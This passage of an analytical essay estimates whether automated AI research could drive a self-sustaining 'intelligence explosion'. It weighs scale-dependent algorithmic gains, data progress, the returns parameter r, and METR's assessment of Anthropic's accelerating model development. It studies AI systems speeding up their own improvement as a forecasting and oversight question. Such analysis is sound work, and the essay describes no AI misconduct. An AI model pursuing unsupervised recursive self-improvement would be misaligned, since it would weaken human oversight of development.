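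The other large scale-dependent advance was a better division of compute between model size and data. Under an earlier rule from OpenAI, model size grew roughly as *C*^0.73, where *C* is training compute. The Chinchilla study found that model size should grow more slowly, leaving more compute for extra data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

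The smaller improvements tested seem to help about equally at every scale. They include better ways to encode a token's position and different normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes predicts a total gain of 3.4x, but making all four at once gave only 1.3x.

They estimate that efficiency at the frontier rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930.) On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new division of compute account for 88% of the rise. At 10^15 operations, all the changes they tested raised efficiency by a combined factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total to about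 76, or 1.5-fold a year. The frontier figure leaves out the gains from data and tokens, so the gap would be wider if both figures included them.

This makes it risky to project past rates forward. In one calculation, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. The same series is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against them it shows no gain over time. The progress in the first comparison comes entirely from more compute.

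The frontier figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from very small runs to runs about 100,000 times as large. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10^16 operations, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs much less than transformers at large scale, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that mixture-of-experts designs are worth far more than a factor of 2, and that this factor grows with compute. That would make past progress even more dependent on scale.

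Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested the distinction directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) by training small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. They expected some methods to help at any scale and others only with more compute. The table shows each method's gain over the plain model, where a figure below 1 means the method needed more training to reach the same error.

| Method | Expected to need scale? | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
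|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, which saves compute on long texts. A researcher who tried it only on the smaller model would have thought it harmful. In the larger one, it was about as good as the plain model. The last two rows fit the theory, though neither method has a reported gain above 1. (The published errors suggest they did slightly better than this. Both methods ended with a lower error than the plain model at the larger size, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's own definition.)

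Sanderson and colleagues conclude that software progress would continue on fixed hardware because some methods help at every scale. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest, since the combined gain from those methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two sizes tested, it is impossible to tell whether the gain would level off or disappear.

The paper's other example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that was no better. This shows how much compute better software can save, but DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which the paper classes as scale-dependent. A company can have fewer chips than its rivals and still have enough to benefit from such methods.

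### Better algorithms or better data

Software seems to have improved faster than a few changes in network design can easily explain. At tenfold a year, training would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models use fairly similar algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because most of it comes from better data.

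Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this for the years from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public text dataset. They trained small models using combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

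Patel and Han call the gains from newer text and newer recipes mostly independent, because the two effects on benchmark scores nearly add up. But their compute figures suggest considerable overlap. The newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold were independent, the combined gain would be about 44-fold.

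The balance between data and recipes may be different at the frontier. A small model can absorb little, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, but a large one can learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to reread it many times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Recipes matter more at scale because many improvements to them keep very large training runs from failing. Patel and Han accept both points.

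Which explanation is right matters to the software-only case. Patel and Han found their gains without increasing compute, so if similar gains are available at the frontier, automated researchers could pursue them on a fixed stock of chips. Greenblatt told them that much past data work was the kind automated researchers could do by trial and error. Epoch AI also thinks a cap on training compute might restrict data improvements less than algorithmic ones.

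Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, which limits how much better a selection can get. Some measured gains also come from distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation could let a company run more copies of its automated researchers, but it doesn't by itself make the best ones more capable.

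### Epoch's two corrections

Epoch AI makes two corrections to earlier estimates of *r*, one raising it and the other lowering it. The first is that software has probably improved faster than those estimates assumed. Many of them used threefold a year, while Epoch's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Epoch says this should raise *r* several-fold. But *r* counts doublings, and threefold a year is 1.6 doublings while tenfold is 3.3, so *r* would only roughly double.

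Even that depends on whether tenfold is right for the whole period over which people measured research effort. Epoch thinks progress may have sped up recently, in which case the older figure could be reasonable for the earlier years. Epoch also reports Whitfill's objection that its statistical method ignores differences between companies' software, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the method implies.

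The second correction lowers *r*, because the estimates come from years when training runs were growing. After the transformer appeared, companies became more efficient relative to the LSTM each time they bought more chips, even if their researchers discovered nothing new. Weighing both corrections, Epoch thinks an explosion is less likely than it did before, but still gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

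### What halving would do to r

Forethought considers the possibility that software would have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. The same research effort would then have produced half as many doublings, which would halve *r*. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, below the threshold of 1, and each doubling of software would take between 4% and 59% longer than the one before. Forethought grants that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion, though it classifies the problem as a shortage of compute, not data.

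Progress would still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and *r* was 0.6, software would improve about 20-fold in the first year. If the freeze also made the first doubling take two months, software would improve about tenfold.

Forethought assumes the halving, and introduces it with a "perhaps". The support comes from Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, which use an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (14.4 doublings) between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold (7.3 doublings, or about half as many) if every training run had been held at 10^18 operations.

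Whether software progress continues depends heavily on the level at which compute is fixed. The next table applies the newer curves to 2012 through 2023 and compares the gain at each fixed level with the full 3,360-fold rise.

| Every run held at | Gain from LSTM to modern transformer | Share of doublings kept | *r* of 1.2 becomes | *r* of 1.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations | 6 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.43 |
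| 10^18 operations | 90 | 55% | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| 10^19 operations | 220 | 66% | 0.80 | 1.26 |

An explosion would begin with compute frozen at the level companies had already reached, so the fairest historical comparison is a freeze near the start of the period. The larger of the two original transformers, in 2017, took about 2 × 10^19 operations to train, which makes the last two rows more relevant than the first. With these figures, the estimate of *r* for language models stays slightly above 1, while the lowest estimate falls below 1. An *r* of 1.9 stays above 1 if software keeps at least 53% of its pace, but an *r* of 1.2 does so only if software keeps about 83%. Nobody can measure the share accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below 53%.

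Most of the gain in the table also comes from a single invention, the transformer. Patel and Han's experiment covers later years, when no change was as large. They found a gain of 1.57-fold a year at fixed compute, which is about 40% as many doublings as in the older estimate of threefold a year. That would bring *r* down to between 0.5 and 0.8. The comparison is rough because they used different tests and left out synthetic data.

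Epoch's two corrections could also cancel out. If faster software progress doubles the estimate for language models and fixed training compute halves it, *r* is still about 1.9. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 and the median of 1.2 in Forethought's simulation already include a reduction for fixed compute, so halving them would count that reduction twice.

Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely, according to Forethought's notes. Each increase in compute may make previously useless methods worth using. If companies build up an enormous stock of chips before AI research is automated, many of these methods may still be undiscovered when automation begins, and the automated researchers could benefit from them without more chips. This is more plausible if compute grew quickly just before automation, because human researchers would have had little time to find the methods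 that work at the new scale.

### How to measure the loss

The most direct test would extend Patel and Han's experiment to larger runs, as they suggest. Researchers would train models with each year's recipe on each year's text at several fixed levels of compute, give every model the same post-training, and see how much of the measured progress remains at each level. Seven recipes and seven collections of text make 49 runs, which at 10^22 operations each would take about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is less than twice the compute of GPT-3, and around 0.2% of Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos. Tuning and repeated runs would add to the total, but a leading company could easily supply the compute.

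This would show how much known methods are worth without more training compute, but not whether researchers could have found them without larger experiments. To test that, a company could adapt the trial of different compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill want. It would give one group of researchers steadily larger runs, limit another to small runs of a fixed size, and then test both groups' best methods at the same large scale. The final test would have to include methods that looked poor in the second group's runs, since those may be the ones that need larger runs to work well.

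## How strong the loop is now

Until a company runs such trials, outsiders have to estimate the loop's strength from public data and companies' reports on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research at least 15% more productive.

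The condition multiplies three numbers:

*r* × (proportional gain in research per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. For the last number they use 6.5, which is how many points ECI rises when training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so raising ECI by one point takes about 15% more efficiency. With *r* at 1, research effort has to grow by the same proportion as efficiency to keep progress steady, so a new point speeds up progress only if it makes research more than 15% more productive.

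They had almost no direct evidence on the middle number. As a rough guide, they used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

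The 9% figure looks too high for three reasons. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though they estimated a threefold gain in speed. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point. Finally, if labour has a weight of 0.6, as in Greenblatt's calculation, a fourfold gain in labour raises research output by 2.3 times, or 5% per point.

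On the other hand, 9% is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the first ones did. Suppose the first ten points raised productivity by a third and the last six tripled it. The average would still be 9% per point, but the current return would be 20% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

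| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | No |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | Yes |
| Research effort grows fourfold a year, not threefold | 19% | No |
| Fixed compute halves software progress | 31% | No |
| Tenfold efficiency growth, halved by fixed compute | 15% | No |

Epoch's tenfold estimate would therefore reverse the conclusion, unless about half of that progress depended on growing compute. The fourfold case is also realistic. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests research effort is now growing faster than the older figures imply. Cunningham and colleagues mention this figure but don't use it, because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

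### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as Cunningham and colleagues cite it, reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But when code takes less effort to write, people write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive.

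The same problem affects counts of automated tasks. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now take none, people have about 35% more time for everything else. The gain is smaller if nobody would have done some of those tasks by hand, and it could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. A reader of Redwood Research's newsletter calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

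OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The 100-fold rise in the share of compute going to coding models measures spending, and the share must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100%.

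In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These tasks are closer than lines of code to what the loop needs, so a lack of improvement on them would be serious evidence against rapid acceleration. But Naam wrote before outsiders had seen results from the companies' unreleased models.

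Interviews with researchers suggest why gains in coding can fail to bring similar gains in research progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce plenty of ideas.

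Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One researcher at a leading company saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Only two participants clearly rejected the idea of AI recursively improving itself. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers about explosive growth, however. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the gains in the companies' figures. The sample was small and not random, as only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

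Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the software developers in its trials had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trials therefore miss many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate of how much AI helps is probably too low.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

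A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did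 not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that AI mainly assisted researchers rather than replacing them.

If half of the earlier progress came from software, as Forethought assumes, and compute kept contributing the same amount of progress each year, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast. This large speedup doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself, because training compute was still growing, even if no faster than before.

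The choice of data also matters. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods. In May 2026, Todd noticed a similar gap in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Anthropic's index, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch's index. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. Those tasks matter most for the loop, but METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because they are easy to check.

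Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and RL. That was almost a year before Claude Code was released, so coding agents could not have caused it. A single new training method may produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR measured. METR had unpublished evidence about causes, which may be why it attributes most of the acceleration it measured to AI.

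Anthropic's own estimates have been close to METR's but usually lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card of Opus 5.5, released in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR attributed its own higher figure to including unreleased models. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk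 Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls in October. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling applied to all of the company's research, it would meet the 15% condition as long as the new model was less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

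METR saw no sign of a shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding is also only limited evidence against the synergy argument's prediction of bottlenecks, because compute was growing and is likely to keep growing.

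### More kinds of task, or cheaper ones

A company's AI can contribute more to research by doing kinds of task that only people could do before, or by doing its existing tasks better or with less compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the first capability and the second efficiency, and argues that a software-only explosion needs both.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited automated labour, research output cannot exceed

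*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do alone. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ is 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

If only capability improves, the company spreads the same automated labour over more tasks. With 1,000 people and enough compute to do the work of 4,000 more, its output can't exceed that of 5,000 researchers, even if AI can do almost every task.

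Efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks must each pass a threshold like the one for *r*. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines an estimate based on the falling price of running open models with three estimates based on training. By this combined estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From the task lengths in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

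Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied these inputs. Tadepalli describes this figure as the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. On this view, companies that publish the share of tasks AI does are reporting on the condition that is probably easier to meet. Publishing the cost of getting a fixed quality of work from a model would be more informative.

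Anthropic's figures suggest that the capability condition may be harder to meet than METR's time horizon implies. The share of work not led by Claude fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, whereas Tadepalli's method predicts a fall to less than 30% at the pace of METR's time horizon. Using Anthropic's rate instead lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because a company may be slow to hand over tasks its models can already do, and "leading" a task may be a stricter standard than completing it half the time. But it suggests that real research may be harder to automate than METR's test tasks.

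Tadepalli's result conflicts less with the 15% and 9% calibration than it may seem to. He gives conditions under which growth would eventually accelerate as AI takes over more of the work, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether growth is already accelerating without growing inputs. A loop that is too weak today could still pass the threshold later. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't test the shortage version of the synergy argument.

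### What companies could publish

None of these measures isolates the contribution of feedback into pre-training. If a new model scores five points higher, the gain could come from text its predecessor wrote, users' coding sessions, a better network design or a larger training run. METR's 80% doesn't isolate feedback either, because an agent that finds a bug in an experiment and a model that writes pre-training text both count as AI speeding up research.

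A company could measure the loop's strength by comparing two large models that differ only in whether their pre-training included material from the previous model. Nobody has published such a comparison. The difference in the models' ECI scores after the same post-training would measure the gain from one round of the loop. Repeating the comparison for the next model would show whether that gain was growing or shrinking.

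Cunningham and colleagues list other data that companies could publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, and how much efficiency has improved at several scales
- research spending on staff, experiments, data and running models as researchers
- how well AI systems do on the company's real training problems

They also suggest cheaper substitutes for a randomised trial of research budgets. One is to vary only the amount of AI labour. An even cheaper one is for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would suggest whether researchers and compute are complements.

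Companies have commercial reasons to keep much of this private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks.
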